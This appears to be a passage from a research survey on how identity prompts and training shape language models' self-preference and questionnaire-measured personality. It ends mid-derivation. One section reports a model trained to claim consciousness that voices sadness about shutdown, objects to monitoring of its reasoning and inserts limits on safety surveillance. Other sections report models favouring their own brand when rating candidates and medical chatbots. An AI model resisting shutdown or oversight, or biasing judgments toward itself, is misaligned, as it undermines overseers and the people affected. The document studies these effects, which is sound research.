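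A manipulation check helps explain the difference. Lehr and colleagues ran the same task but replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with words for the self ("I", "mine", "myself") and for others ("they", "theirs", "other"). A model that has adopted a name should pair it with the self words. GPT-4o did so under both true and false names. When the prompt called Gemini 2.0 Flash ChatGPT, it still made 44% of its pairings as if it were Gemini, compared with 4% when the prompt called it Claude. Its preference probably failed to reverse because it never fully adopted the name ChatGPT. The check's weakness is that it uses the same format as the main test, so a model that simply attached the name in its prompt to the more fitting list of words would pass the check and also appear to have a preference.

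Gemini 2.0 Flash also lacks a baseline, because no experiment gives it the two names without a system prompt. Some of its 0.989 could therefore come from a preference for the word "Gemini" that it has regardless of the prompt. The last two rows of the table suggest this, since it favoured Gemini whichever identity the prompt denied.

The main result held when the instructions were reworded in three ways and when the test used words about usefulness, such as "accurate" and "unhelpful". In these tests, GPT-4o scored at least 0.846 under its true name and at most 0.001 under Gemini's. The scores of four open models also depended partly on the name they were given. A false name lowered the score from 0.643 to 0.063 for Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.991 to 0.318 for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 0.913 to 0.393 for Mistral Large 3. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 0.958 to 0.606, so it still slightly preferred itself.

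The preference also extended to companies. GPT-4o's score for OpenAI over Google fell from 0.979 when the prompt used its true name to 0.100 when the prompt called it Gemini. Preferences between chief executives changed less. Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to Anthropic's Dario Amodei by almost the same margin whether the prompt called it Gemini or Claude.

### Is it the name or the identity?

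Lehr and colleagues told the models what they were not, to test whether any mention of a name in the system prompt makes a model favour that name, an effect psychologists call priming. If mention were enough, "You are not ChatGPT" would raise the score for GPT about as much as "You are ChatGPT" does. It did not come close, so priming cannot be the whole explanation.

The result depends on the wording, although Lehr and colleagues call it decisive support for identity. Two of the three wordings add that the model is a prominent or major model from elsewhere. Since the task offers only two names, this comes close to telling the model that it is the other one. With these wordings, GPT-4o moved away from the name in the prompt, as the identity explanation predicts. The third wording only denies an identity ("You are not Gemini Flash or any other model trained by Google"). With it, GPT-4o favoured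 Gemini, scoring 0.378 for itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Gemini under both denials, but more strongly when the prompt mentioned Gemini (0.870) than when it mentioned ChatGPT (0.711). Mentioning a name therefore has some effect on its own, as the researchers accept, but much less than an affirmative statement of identity.

The identity statement could instead bring out opinions about a company that the model picked up in training. The researchers ruled this out by inventing a model, Kingo, and a company, Ramp AI, that supposedly trained it. Neither model they tested can have learned a good opinion of Kingo in training. Under its true name, GPT-4o preferred GPT to Kingo with a score of 0.923. When the prompt called it Kingo, the score was 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell from 0.915 to 0.055. But the Kingo test doesn't rule out priming, because the name also appears in the prompt. A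 prompt that mentioned Kingo as another model would have tested for that.

### Is it role-play?

Lehr and colleagues argue that a model told "You are Kingo" is not just playing a character called Kingo who thinks well of himself. Their evidence is the neutrality control, in which the prompt adds that the model should be "neutral and unbiased". They reason that a model that was only playing a part should then act unbiased. GPT-4o's score under its true name fell only from 0.943 to 0.835, and Gemini's barely changed.

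The control shows that a simple instruction doesn't remove the preference, but it cannot show where the preference comes from. The prompt still includes "You are ChatGPT", so the model could be playing a ChatGPT that tries to be fair and fails, as a person might. Researchers could compare this with a case that everyone agrees is role-play, such as telling GPT-4o that it is a salesman for Gemini who should be neutral and unbiased. If it still favoured Gemini, that would show that a preference can survive the instruction even when it is only part of a role.

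The averages also understate the instruction's effect because they exclude refusals, which are arguably the most neutral response to a request to call one of two products "agony". GPT-4o refused 65 of 480 requests when the prompt asked it to be neutral and unbiased, and 91 of 480 when the prompt asked only for neutrality. It refused none in the original experiment.

Lehr and colleagues' other argument rests on a version of the task that used pronouns instead of names. With no system prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.999 for pairing "I", "me" and "myself" with pleasant words, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.780. The researchers point out that nobody had assigned the models a role. But if Marks and colleagues are right that post-training selects an Assistant character, a model without a system prompt is already playing a role. The pronouns also may not refer to the model. Writers may use "me" in warmer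 contexts than "they" or "other", and Lehr and colleagues suggest that the association could come from the language of the training data.

On that view of post-training, a real preference may not be clearly distinct from role-play, because ChatGPT would also be a character, with far more training behind it than Kingo. Researchers can still test whether the preference affects anything besides word lists.

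### Job candidates and medical chatbots

In the last set of experiments, the model rated a job candidate, a proposal for security software or a medical chatbot on seven-point scales. Each description came in two versions that favoured different AI systems. In one version, for example, the candidate expected GPT to transform life on Earth and thought its rival was overrated, and in the other the two systems were swapped. These are GPT-4o's average ratings when the rival was Gemini.

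| Item rated | Called ChatGPT: GPT version | Called ChatGPT: Gemini version | Called Gemini: GPT version | Called Gemini: Gemini version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | 5.17 | 4.98 | 5.05 | 5.12 |
| Security software | 5.74 | 5.62 | 5.60 | 5.88 |
| Safety of medical chatbot | 4.77 | 4.61 | 4.57 | 5.12 |

GPT-4o gave significantly higher ratings to the version that matched its stated identity in all twelve comparisons, including six against Claude. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in eight of twelve. It showed no significant difference in three, and in the last it rated a chatbot built on Claude as safer, even though the prompt had correctly told it that it was Gemini.

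Most of the differences are under a quarter of a point. They are statistically large only because the model gives nearly the same rating every time. Lehr and colleagues also report that if one rating is drawn at random from each version, the matching version's is higher 65.6% of the time. That could matter when two candidates are otherwise identical, as they were here, but the experiments don't show whether the preference would outweigh a better CV. The preference for the job candidate also has an innocent explanation, since a firm that asks ChatGPT for advice may well want staff who like ChatGPT. That explanation is less plausible for the hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe.

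The researchers repeated six of the twelve variants with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased, and the winning rate fell only from 66.1% to 64.9%. But each request contained just one version, so the model could not easily detect that it was treating the two versions differently.

### Training a model to say that it is conscious

Developers can also change what a model takes itself to be by training it. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained it on 600 short questions and answers in which it says that it is conscious and has feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. The researchers take no position on whether any model is conscious. To see what else changed, they tested 20 preferences that the training examples never mention, using single questions and longer conversations with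 an automated auditor.

The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and said that it wanted lasting memory and deserved moral consideration. Its responses changed most on self-preservation, autonomy and the privacy of its thoughts. They did not clearly change on having a physical body or on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The same training shifted the responses of two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1, in the same directions but less strongly.

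Some of the changes extended to GPT-4.1's actions. When a simulated colleague asked for help with a proposal to analyse models' reasoning for safety purposes, GPT-4.1 sometimes openly added clauses to limit the surveillance, but only when invited to contribute. It remained helpful even on tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences.

Several control models help narrow down the cause. Chua and colleagues trained one to say that it was running on a toaster, and its behaviour did not differ significantly from that of the original GPT-4.1, so learning to make a strange claim about itself is not enough to change how the model behaves. They trained another to deny being conscious, using answers in the same short format. A third learned to claim that it was a conscious human. It behaved somewhat differently from the model that claimed to be a conscious AI, which suggests that the training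 did more than make GPT-4.1 imitate people.

In the discussion under the researchers' post, one reader argued that the preferences were not really new. The reader asked the original GPT-4.1 to imagine an AI that was certainly conscious and to rate various ways of treating it from −5 (bad) to 5 (good). It gave −4 to deleting the AI's weights, −2 to monitoring its reasoning and +3 to letting it keep memories. Across the 20 topics, these ratings correlated at 0.77 with the trained model's preferences. GPT-4.1 may already have tended to rate the treatment of conscious AIs this way, and the training may only have taught it to classify itself as one. The test used only one answer to one prompt, but the explanation is plausible and requires very little change inside the model.

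Chua and colleagues largely agreed, and said that by "new" they meant preferences the original model did not express. They are more interested in what this explanation leaves out. Claude Opus 4.0, which describes itself as unsure whether it is conscious, expresses many of the same preferences without extra training, but less desire for autonomy. It is also unclear why GPT-4.1 took on the character of a conscious AI that is kind to people, when its training data must contain plenty of portrayals of hostile ones.

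Another reader questioned the error bars, which rested on six observations and, the reader thought, left out the randomness of the auditing conversations. The reader also suspected that the preferences had spread only because the training answers sounded unlike anything GPT-4.1 would write. One of the researchers then trained the model on answers in its own style, and the effect grew. This is evidence against the suspicion, but those answers were also longer and contained more about consciousness, which could explain the increase.

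### How training differs from a prompt

Chua and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 without this training, using a system prompt that told it to act as if it were conscious. Its preferences generally shifted in the same directions as after training, but by much more. The larger shift doesn't show that the prompt changed the model more deeply, because the prompt asks for a performance and is present each time the model answers. The trained model answers without such an instruction, so its answers are better evidence that the identity has become part of its default behaviour, though it may still have learned to play a part.

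A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so deleting the sentence about consciousness restores the original model. Training does change them, so it affects every conversation, including those about cooking or tax, and can alter abilities unrelated to the identity. The control for a prompt can be an irrelevant sentence, but the control for a trained identity has to be a second model given an equal amount of irrelevant training. Both models also need to be trained several times, because two runs on the same data can turn out differently.

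*When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) makes this comparison with unusual care. The researchers trained five small open models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) to answer questions such as "Do you fear death?" as if they had feelings and a self. Each model graded its own answers, and training reinforced the ones with high grades. For the control, the researchers reversed the sign of the reward, which produced a cold, machine-like version. They trained each version five times and subtracted the control's test scores from those of the human-like version.

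The differences were small. All five human-like versions scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower than the machine-like versions on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They gave correct answers slightly more often in a test where the user sometimes suggests a wrong one, but for Qwen3-4B the gain was smaller than the variation between training runs. Subtracting one version's score from the other's removes any damage common to both kinds of training, but we can't tell from the difference whether the human-like version got worse or the machine-like one got better.

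### Looking inside the model for role-play

Prompts can also change what a model says about its own nature without telling it what to be. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) directed GPT, Claude and Gemini models to attend to their own cognitive activity, and the models then described experiences in the first person. When the prompt only introduced ideas about consciousness, they almost always denied having experiences.

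The researchers also tested for role-play in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into features that can be strengthened or suppressed, and picked out features connected with deception and role-play. Suppressing these features made the model's reports of experience much more common, and strengthening the features made the reports rarer. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the reports were an act. It doesn't prove that the reports are sincere, because a feature labelled "role-play" may do other things too.

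*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) used a different method and found no support for the idea that models are hiding something. Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters generally denied being conscious when asked in many different ways. Three kinds of classifier, trained on the models' internal activity to detect whether an answer was truthful, found no clear sign that the denials were false. Both results can hold, since this one concerns models' default answers and the earlier one concerns a special prompt.

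Suppressing features would be a more direct test of role-play than telling a model to be neutral. Lehr and colleagues also tested Llama 3.3 70B, and its preference switched to Qwen when the prompt called it Qwen. Researchers could repeat that experiment with the role-play features suppressed and see whether the preference still changes with the name.

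## Giving a questionnaire to a model

After writing the identity statement and its comparison conditions, a researcher chooses a test for the model. For personality traits, this is usually a questionnaire, or inventory, of short statements called items. Every step in giving a questionnaire to a model involves a choice that can change the score, so two careful studies of the same persona can disagree.

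### Choosing the inventory

Most studies measure the Big Five, five broad traits on which people's personalities differ:

- People high in openness are imaginative, curious and drawn to art.
- People high in conscientiousness are organised, thorough and dependable.
- People high in extraversion are talkative, assertive and energetic.
- People high in agreeableness are kind, trusting and cooperative.
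- People high in neuroticism worry easily and are prone to anger and low spirits.

The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) covers these traits with 44 items, and the IPIP-NEO with 300. The BFI-44 is quicker to run, but it has only about nine items per trait, so a single item that the model misreads affects the trait's score more. The Short Dark Triad has 27 items on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, so it is useful for studying harmful personas. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which clinicians use to assess mental disorders, has 567 true-or-false statements. Some of its scales detect careless or defensive answers.

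In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a survey of personal values, each item describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) gave this survey to models playing fictional characters, after conversations on various topics. When the characters were ranked on each value, their order changed more from topic to topic than people's order does over time.

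Inventory items are widely available online, so a model's training data may include them, along with explanations of what they measure. *FATE-5* (2026), which trains models to express the Big Five personality traits at chosen strengths, therefore uses one inventory for training and another for evaluation. When a persona's description borrows words from one inventory, it also makes sense to test the model with another.

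Some questionnaire items make little sense for a language model. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues rewrote such items in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. Answers to the new items varied about as much as answers to the originals, so ill-fitting content alone does not explain why models answer inconsistently. But the new items may measure different traits, since being critical is not the same as being gloomy, and they have not been formally validated.

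*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to agree or disagree with, and 60 described a scenario with four possible responses. Both kinds covered the same tendencies, but their rankings of the 25 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. A trait score therefore applies only to the question format that produced it, and a persona that changes the score in one format may not change it in another.

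### Writing the instruction

A typical prompt puts the persona and the rules in the system prompt and one item in the user's message. The template in *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) includes an instruction to act like the persona, "a survey participant answering a questionnaire", followed by the questionnaire's own instructions and the required answer format. The persona stays identical for every item, but the template also identifies the task as a survey, so the model may answer as survey-takers do.

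*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, puts a short biography, a questionnaire item and an answer scale in one passage, in that order. The model is asked to match the biography, which might describe someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. The researchers wrote five introductions to the item and five versions of the scale so that no result would depend on a single wording.

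### One item at a time or one long conversation

Asking each item in a fresh conversation keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones and makes the order of the items irrelevant. The reasons for asking all the items in one conversation are that people take questionnaires that way and that users talk to chatbots at length.

*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave a 120-item Big Five inventory to seven models, all now superseded, and compared asking each item alone with asking all the items in one conversation. Each model took the inventory three times, with one detail of the prompt different each time. For each procedure, the table gives the percentage of items that received the same score all three times.

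| What changed | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 / 93 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| Wording of the options | 69 / 93 | 59 / 76 | 25 / 34 | 49 / 83 |
| Order of the options | 45 / 91 | 37 / 41 | 24 / 43 | 33 / 36 |
| Wording of the instruction | 53 / 33 | 46 / 66 | 26 / 33 | 13 / 77 |
| Wording of the item | 54 / 85 | 58 / 65 | 28 / 65 | 47 / 73 |

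This is a strict measure, since a change from 4 to 5 counts as much as a change from 1 to 5. But not all the changes were small. When GPT-4-Turbo answered items alone, its answers on a five-point scale differed by an average of 0.99 points between two option orders.

Including the conversation history made most answers more consistent, but partly because the models imitated their earlier answers. Consistency that comes from imitation is weak evidence of a trait. Sandhan and colleagues showed the imitation by changing every previous answer in the history to "(c)", the neutral option. The models normally chose it for two or three of the 120 items. With the false history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely.

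The conversation also shifted the trait scores, most of all for the two GPT models, so scores from the two procedures are not interchangeable. Scores can also drift within a conversation. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave models clinical personas and had them answer a questionnaire on eating disorders during a neutral dialogue of nine exchanges. In four of five models, the scores rose as the dialogue went on.

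When comparing identities, it is usually better to ask each item in a new conversation, so that the identity statement stays close to the item and earlier answers can't influence later ones. A study of how well an identity persists over a long conversation needs to keep the earlier items and answers in context, and it should use the same set of item orders for every identity.

### Reading the answer

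The simplest way to collect an answer is to ask for a number in a fixed format and have software extract it from the reply. Contreras put each item to each model 30 times, asked for a short structured reply, and could extract an answer from 99.96% of 258,097 responses.

Some models also reveal the probability of each possible next token. A researcher can then compute the expected answer from a single request:

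$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

Here $k$ is a point on the scale and $p_k$ is the probability that the model answers $k$. In the earlier example, with 60% for "4", 30% for "5" and 10% for "3", the expected answer is 4.2. Suppose a persona changes these to 50%, 45% and 5%. The expected answer rises to 4.4, but a researcher who records only the most likely answer gets a 4 both times and misses the effect. Serapio-García and colleagues recorded the most likely option and relied on their many prompt variations to bring out differences.

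For the seven models with available probabilities in Contreras's study, the expected answer and the average of 30 replies correlated at 0.999, so the choice between the two methods is mostly practical. Claude models don't provide these probabilities, so researchers have to sample replies. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used both methods in a survey about the motives of a doctor who discovers a colleague's fraud. It computed expected ratings for Gemma 4 12B and sampled ratings from four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. If a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written, so researchers need more than one request even when the probabilities are available.

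Researchers can also force an answer by restricting the model's output to valid options, as Meyer and colleagues did with open models. This leaves no gaps in the data, but it hides any refusal. Wu and Shi's rule was to discard a rating if the digits together received less than 20% of the probability, and none fell below that limit. Without such a check, a researcher could score a choice between digits that the model was very unlikely to write.

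### When the model declines to answer

Models sometimes decline an item or reply that an AI has no personality. Contreras cites work by Xie and colleagues (2025) in which leading models refused about 30% of items on standard human scales. In Contreras's study, no model refused more than 0.1%. The new items probably helped, because they describe what a chatbot tends to do instead of asking what it feels.

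Refusals distort results most when they depend on the identity the model is given. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) gave 627 personas to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three times each. The model refused completely at least once for 107 personas, and all three times for 17. Refusals were more common for personas who were aged 15 to 18, had no high-school education or were very religious. Dropping the refusals shrinks these groups, and the remaining answers may not be typical of them. The paper counts refusals before scoring and reports them separately.

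A refusal should be recorded as missing, not as a 3 on a five-point scale. Suppose a model answers 5 in four conversations and declines in six. Filling the gaps with 3s gives an average of 3.8, as if the model had mild views. The report should instead give an average of 5.0 from the four answers and state that 60% are missing. Tosato and colleagues went further and discarded an entire run if one answer was invalid. This keeps formatting errors out of the data, but it removes the most runs from whichever persona refuses most.

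If many answers are missing, the researcher can reword the instruction. *R.U.Psycho?*, for example, uses a template that tells the model to pick the closest option when none is correct. The researcher then has to use the new wording in every condition, including the baseline, and collect the earlier answers again, because a persona can itself stop the model from objecting to the questions. Without a persona, a model may respond that it has no personality, yet answer readily as a retired teacher. When a reply contains both a disclaimer and a number, it is best to record both.

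### Scoring a four-item scale by hand

Inventories usually include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement means less of the trait. If answers run from 1 to 5, the researcher subtracts the answer to each reverse-keyed item from 6, then averages the scores. The invented example below measures extraversion at baseline and with the persona "You are a lighthouse keeper". Each answer is an average over ten fresh conversations.

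| Item | Baseline answer | Baseline score | Keeper's answer | Keeper's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am the life of the party | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| I start conversations | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| I keep in the background (reverse) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| I have little to say (reverse) | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Average | | 3.7 | | 2.0 |

The persona lowers extraversion by 1.7 points. If the researcher forgot to reverse the last two items, the averages would be 2.90 and 2.85, and the persona would seem to have almost no effect. The reversal is therefore worth checking by hand on a few answers before collecting thousands. Reverse-keyed items also help detect a model that agrees with everything, a problem covered in the next section.

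The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, scores from different models without a persona covered almost the whole scale, while models with a healthy persona scored near the bottom. The effect of the same clinical persona could therefore look large or small. For a questionnaire about human symptoms, a healthy persona is the more meaningful baseline, because it is unclear what an assistant's answers about its own eating refer to.

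### Repeating the test

Repeating an identical prompt may reveal little. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, 30% of the combinations of item and condition produced the same score in all 50 runs. Such agreement shows that the model is consistent about one wording, but not that another wording would give the same result.

Tosato and colleagues built a test framework called PERSIST to measure how much models' answers change when questions are reworded or reordered. They collected over two million responses. The main comparison covered 25 open models, with 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. The models took the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad in 250 random orders. Another model wrote 100 paraphrases of each item, and two of the researchers checked them. The temperature was 0 in most experiments. Earlier questions and answers usually stayed in the conversation, so the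 order could affect later answers.

Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3 on the five-point scale. For one question, nine 4s and a 5 in ten runs would give a standard deviation of 0.3. If each question varied this much independently, the standard deviation of a trait score, which averages about nine questions, would be only about 0.1. The answers may well not be independent within one conversation, since an unusual early answer can influence later ones. The result is a good reason to vary the order and wording of the questions, but it is weak support for the researchers' broader suggestion that current models lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. Larger models also gave more extreme trait scores, which leave less room for variation, so some of their steadiness may come from the limits of the scale.

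Several effects depended on model size. Keeping the conversation history made answers much more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, but less variable in the four larger ones. Paraphrasing made the larger models' answers more variable than reordering alone did, but had no clear extra effect on the smaller models. Sandhan and colleagues cite a contrasting result from Huang and colleagues, who found personality scores largely robust to such changes. According to *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, that test covered 2,500 combinations of instruction, item wording, language, answer labels and order. The findings may be compatible, since the average score for a trait can stay stable while individual answers change.

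PERSIST mostly found that models answered less consistently when they reasoned first. Variability rose with reasoning effort in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and it was higher with reasoning than without it in the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude families (the Claude models were Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1). Yet most of the models for which the researchers had probabilities became more certain of each individual answer. Tosato and colleagues explain that a model writes a different justification on each run and then answers in line with it. These experiments used a temperature of 0.6, so chance could affect every token of the reasoning, and a model that answered directly had far fewer tokens in which to diverge. A questionnaire therefore needs more repetitions when the model reasons more, even if each answer looks confident.

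### What personas did to the scores in PERSIST

PERSIST also compared the ordinary assistant with a teacher, a Buddhist monk and two clinical personas, one antisocial and one with schizophrenia. The clinical descriptions followed the criteria in DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders.

The average scores shifted as expected. The teacher and the monk scored lower than the assistant on neuroticism and the dark traits, and the teacher scored higher on the other four of the Big Five. The clinical personas scored higher than the assistant on the undesirable traits and lower on the desirable ones.

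The personas also changed how much the answers varied. The monk's answers varied less than the assistant's, and those of the persona with schizophrenia varied more. Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency might be a sign of misalignment, and in their abstract they attribute higher variability to misaligned personas in general. But their results show a significant increase only for the persona with schizophrenia, and a model might portray that character by answering erratically. Low variability is just as ambiguous, because a saintly character who always picks the lowest option on the dark traits will show no variation. Whatever the cause of these differences, a researcher who runs every persona the same number of times will know some of the averages more precisely than others.

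### Do the scores hold together?

Serapio-García and colleagues asked whether questionnaire scores from models meet the standards that psychologists set for human tests. The final version of their study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), covers 18 base and instruction-tuned models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families.

A test of reliability needs many respondents, and a model is only one, so the researchers created variation by combining 50 biographies, the five introductions and the five answer scales into 1,250 simulated respondents. Each answered 419 items, which included the IPIP-NEO, the BFI-44 and scales for 11 related characteristics, for a total of 523,750 answers per model.

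They measured reliability mainly with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the items of a scale rise and fall together:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$ across respondents, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If scores on all items rise and fall together by the same amount, alpha is 1. The researchers required at least 0.70 on alpha and on two similar statistics.

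GPT-4o's Cronbach's alphas on the five IPIP-NEO scales ranged from 0.95 to 0.97. Those of Llama 2 70B, a base model, ranged from −0.63 to 0.07, while its instruction-tuned counterpart's ranged from 0.81 to 0.93. Larger instruction-tuned models were more reliable than smaller ones, but base models were unreliable even at large sizes.

They then tested validity. Two scales for the same trait should agree, and GPT-4o's IPIP-NEO and BFI scores correlated at 0.90 on average. Scales for different traits should agree much less, and the researchers required a gap of at least 0.40 between the two kinds of correlation. GPT-4o passed with 0.48 and GPT-3.5 Turbo failed with 0.28. Finally, each trait should correlate with the characteristics that accompany it in people. Agreeable people, for example, tend to be less aggressive. The larger instruction-tuned models mostly showed these patterns.

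The study's conclusion, that scores from some models under specific prompts are reliable and valid, is suitably narrow. The biographies narrow it further, because some include remarks such as "I'm usually very shy". A high alpha therefore partly shows that a model applies such a remark consistently across items about shyness. This consistency is useful in a persona experiment, but it doesn't establish that the model has a level of extraversion of its own.

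### Setting a trait at nine levels

In the second half of the study, Serapio-García and colleagues used prompts to raise and lower traits. They collected 104 adjectives in opposite pairs, such as silent and talkative, and combined them with words of degree. For extraversion, level 1 uses phrases such as "extremely introverted", level 4 "a bit introverted", level 5 "neither introverted nor extraverted" and level 9 "extremely extraverted". Combining nine levels of each of five traits with 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts. The table shows how much the median IPIP-NEO score for each trait changed between levels 1 and 9 of that trait.

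| Trait | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.12 to 4.42 | 1.74 to 4.05 | 2.62 to 3.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.23 to 4.85 | 1.86 to 4.58 | 2.57 to 3.42 |
| Extraversion | 1.02 to 4.90 | 1.16 to 4.40 | 2.32 to 3.10 |
| Agreeableness | 1.07 to 4.66 | 2.23 to 4.47 | 2.33 to 3.27 |
| Neuroticism | 1.27 to 4.60 | 1.55 to 3.83 | 2.75 to 3.44 |

GPT-4o's scores covered nearly the whole scale, and Mistral 7B Instruct's covered less than a quarter of it. Scores also followed the intermediate levels. In eleven of the twelve models tested, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the score was at least 0.80. Setting all five traits at once, each extremely high or extremely low, was harder. GPT-4o's scores still moved by at least 2.5 points on average, but the median agreeableness of Flan-PaLM 8B moved only from 2.88 to 3.52. *SAC*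 (2025) extends this kind of control to sixteen traits.

These large shifts are less impressive than they look, because the persona again nearly contains the answers. The researchers chose its adjectives to match the facets of the IPIP-NEO, the inventory they also used to measure the result.

A writing task tested the models outside the questionnaire. GPT-4o, Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct wrote social media posts from the same 2,250 prompts. The posts were rated by Apply Magic Sauce, a tool trained on real users' status updates to estimate personality from text. Averaged over the five traits, each model's correlation between requested and rated levels was between 0.68 and 0.82. The lowest correlation for a single trait was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B. When that model was instructed to be extremely low in neuroticism, its posts were full of words like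 "happy" and "relaxing". When it was instructed to be extremely high, "hate" and "depressed" were common.

Questionnaire scores and ratings of the posts correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. This comparison is skewed in the models' favor because their profiles ran from one extreme to the other, and a wider range of people would also produce a higher correlation. More importantly, the prompts for both tasks contained the same adjectives, so the experiment shows that a trait prompt affects writing as well as ratings. A later section discusses whether a score predicts conduct without such a prompt.

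### Clinical scales and a model that says "true"

*MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva et al., 2025) uses prompts to give models particular traits, then tests them with the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The prompts combine 100 everyday biographies with sentences for 15 clinical themes, each in an opposite, a weak and a strong version. For depression, the opposite version includes "I am a positive person", and the strong one describes someone with no illusions about success. So that even base models would give an answer, each model completed a sentence about its own test result with "true" or "false".

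The MMPI reports scores on a standardised scale, $T = 50 + 10(x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $x$ is the raw score and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of a reference group. Vasiliuk and colleagues used 41 language models as the reference group, so a $T$ of 70 for depression means two standard deviations above the average model and has no clinical meaning. In a check on Qwen-2 and Llama 3 models, they added sentences about a symptom to the prompt. Strong sentences moved the scores of large instruction-tuned models in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time, and opposite sentences did so 95% to 97% of the time. Smaller models did about 2% worse. The researchers say this confirms that the test is valid for models, but getting the direction right is fairly easy when the prompt describes the symptom.

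The MMPI's checks on careless answering were more informative. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" to 96% of the statements. The scale for indiscriminate agreement flagged this, and the researchers excluded the model. The BFI-44 and the IPIP-NEO have no built-in check of this kind.

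## Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" to nearly every statement on the MMPI, a pattern that is easy to notice. A milder habit of agreeing is harder to detect because it changes a trait score by a believable amount. If an identity statement strengthens that habit, a researcher may report a change in personality when only the style of answering has changed. Researchers can separate the two by using a questionnaire with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

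### Reliability without validity

A measurement is reliable if its results are similar when it is repeated or when its items are compared with each other. It is valid if it measures what researchers intend it to measure. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, adopt a strict definition of validity from earlier work by Borsboom and others, which requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

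Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for reliability, reflects only how closely the items agree. If all items vary equally, the formula given earlier simplifies to

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

where $k$ is the number of items and $\bar{r}$ is the average correlation between pairs of items, after the researcher has reversed the scores on reverse-keyed items. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.2 give an alpha of 0.71. Length alone can produce a high value, since sixty items with an average correlation of only 0.1 give 0.87.

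Alpha depends on how strongly the items correlate, whatever the cause. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, five of the 56 models each gave a single number as their answer to all 300 items of the IPIP-NEO. Suppose one such model always answers 2, another 3 and another 4, and all three answer ten forward-keyed items about extraversion. Every item correlates perfectly with every other across the three models, so alpha is 1, the highest possible value, even though the scale measures only which number each model repeats.

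### Estimating the trait and the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe each answer with one equation:

$$x_{ij} = m + s_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$, and $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale). The respondent's trait level is $\theta_i$, the response bias is $b_i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The keying $s_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so the trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

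Let $F$ be the average answer to the forward-keyed items and $R$ the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any reversal. Over many items the noise roughly cancels, which leaves

$$F = \theta + b \qquad\qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

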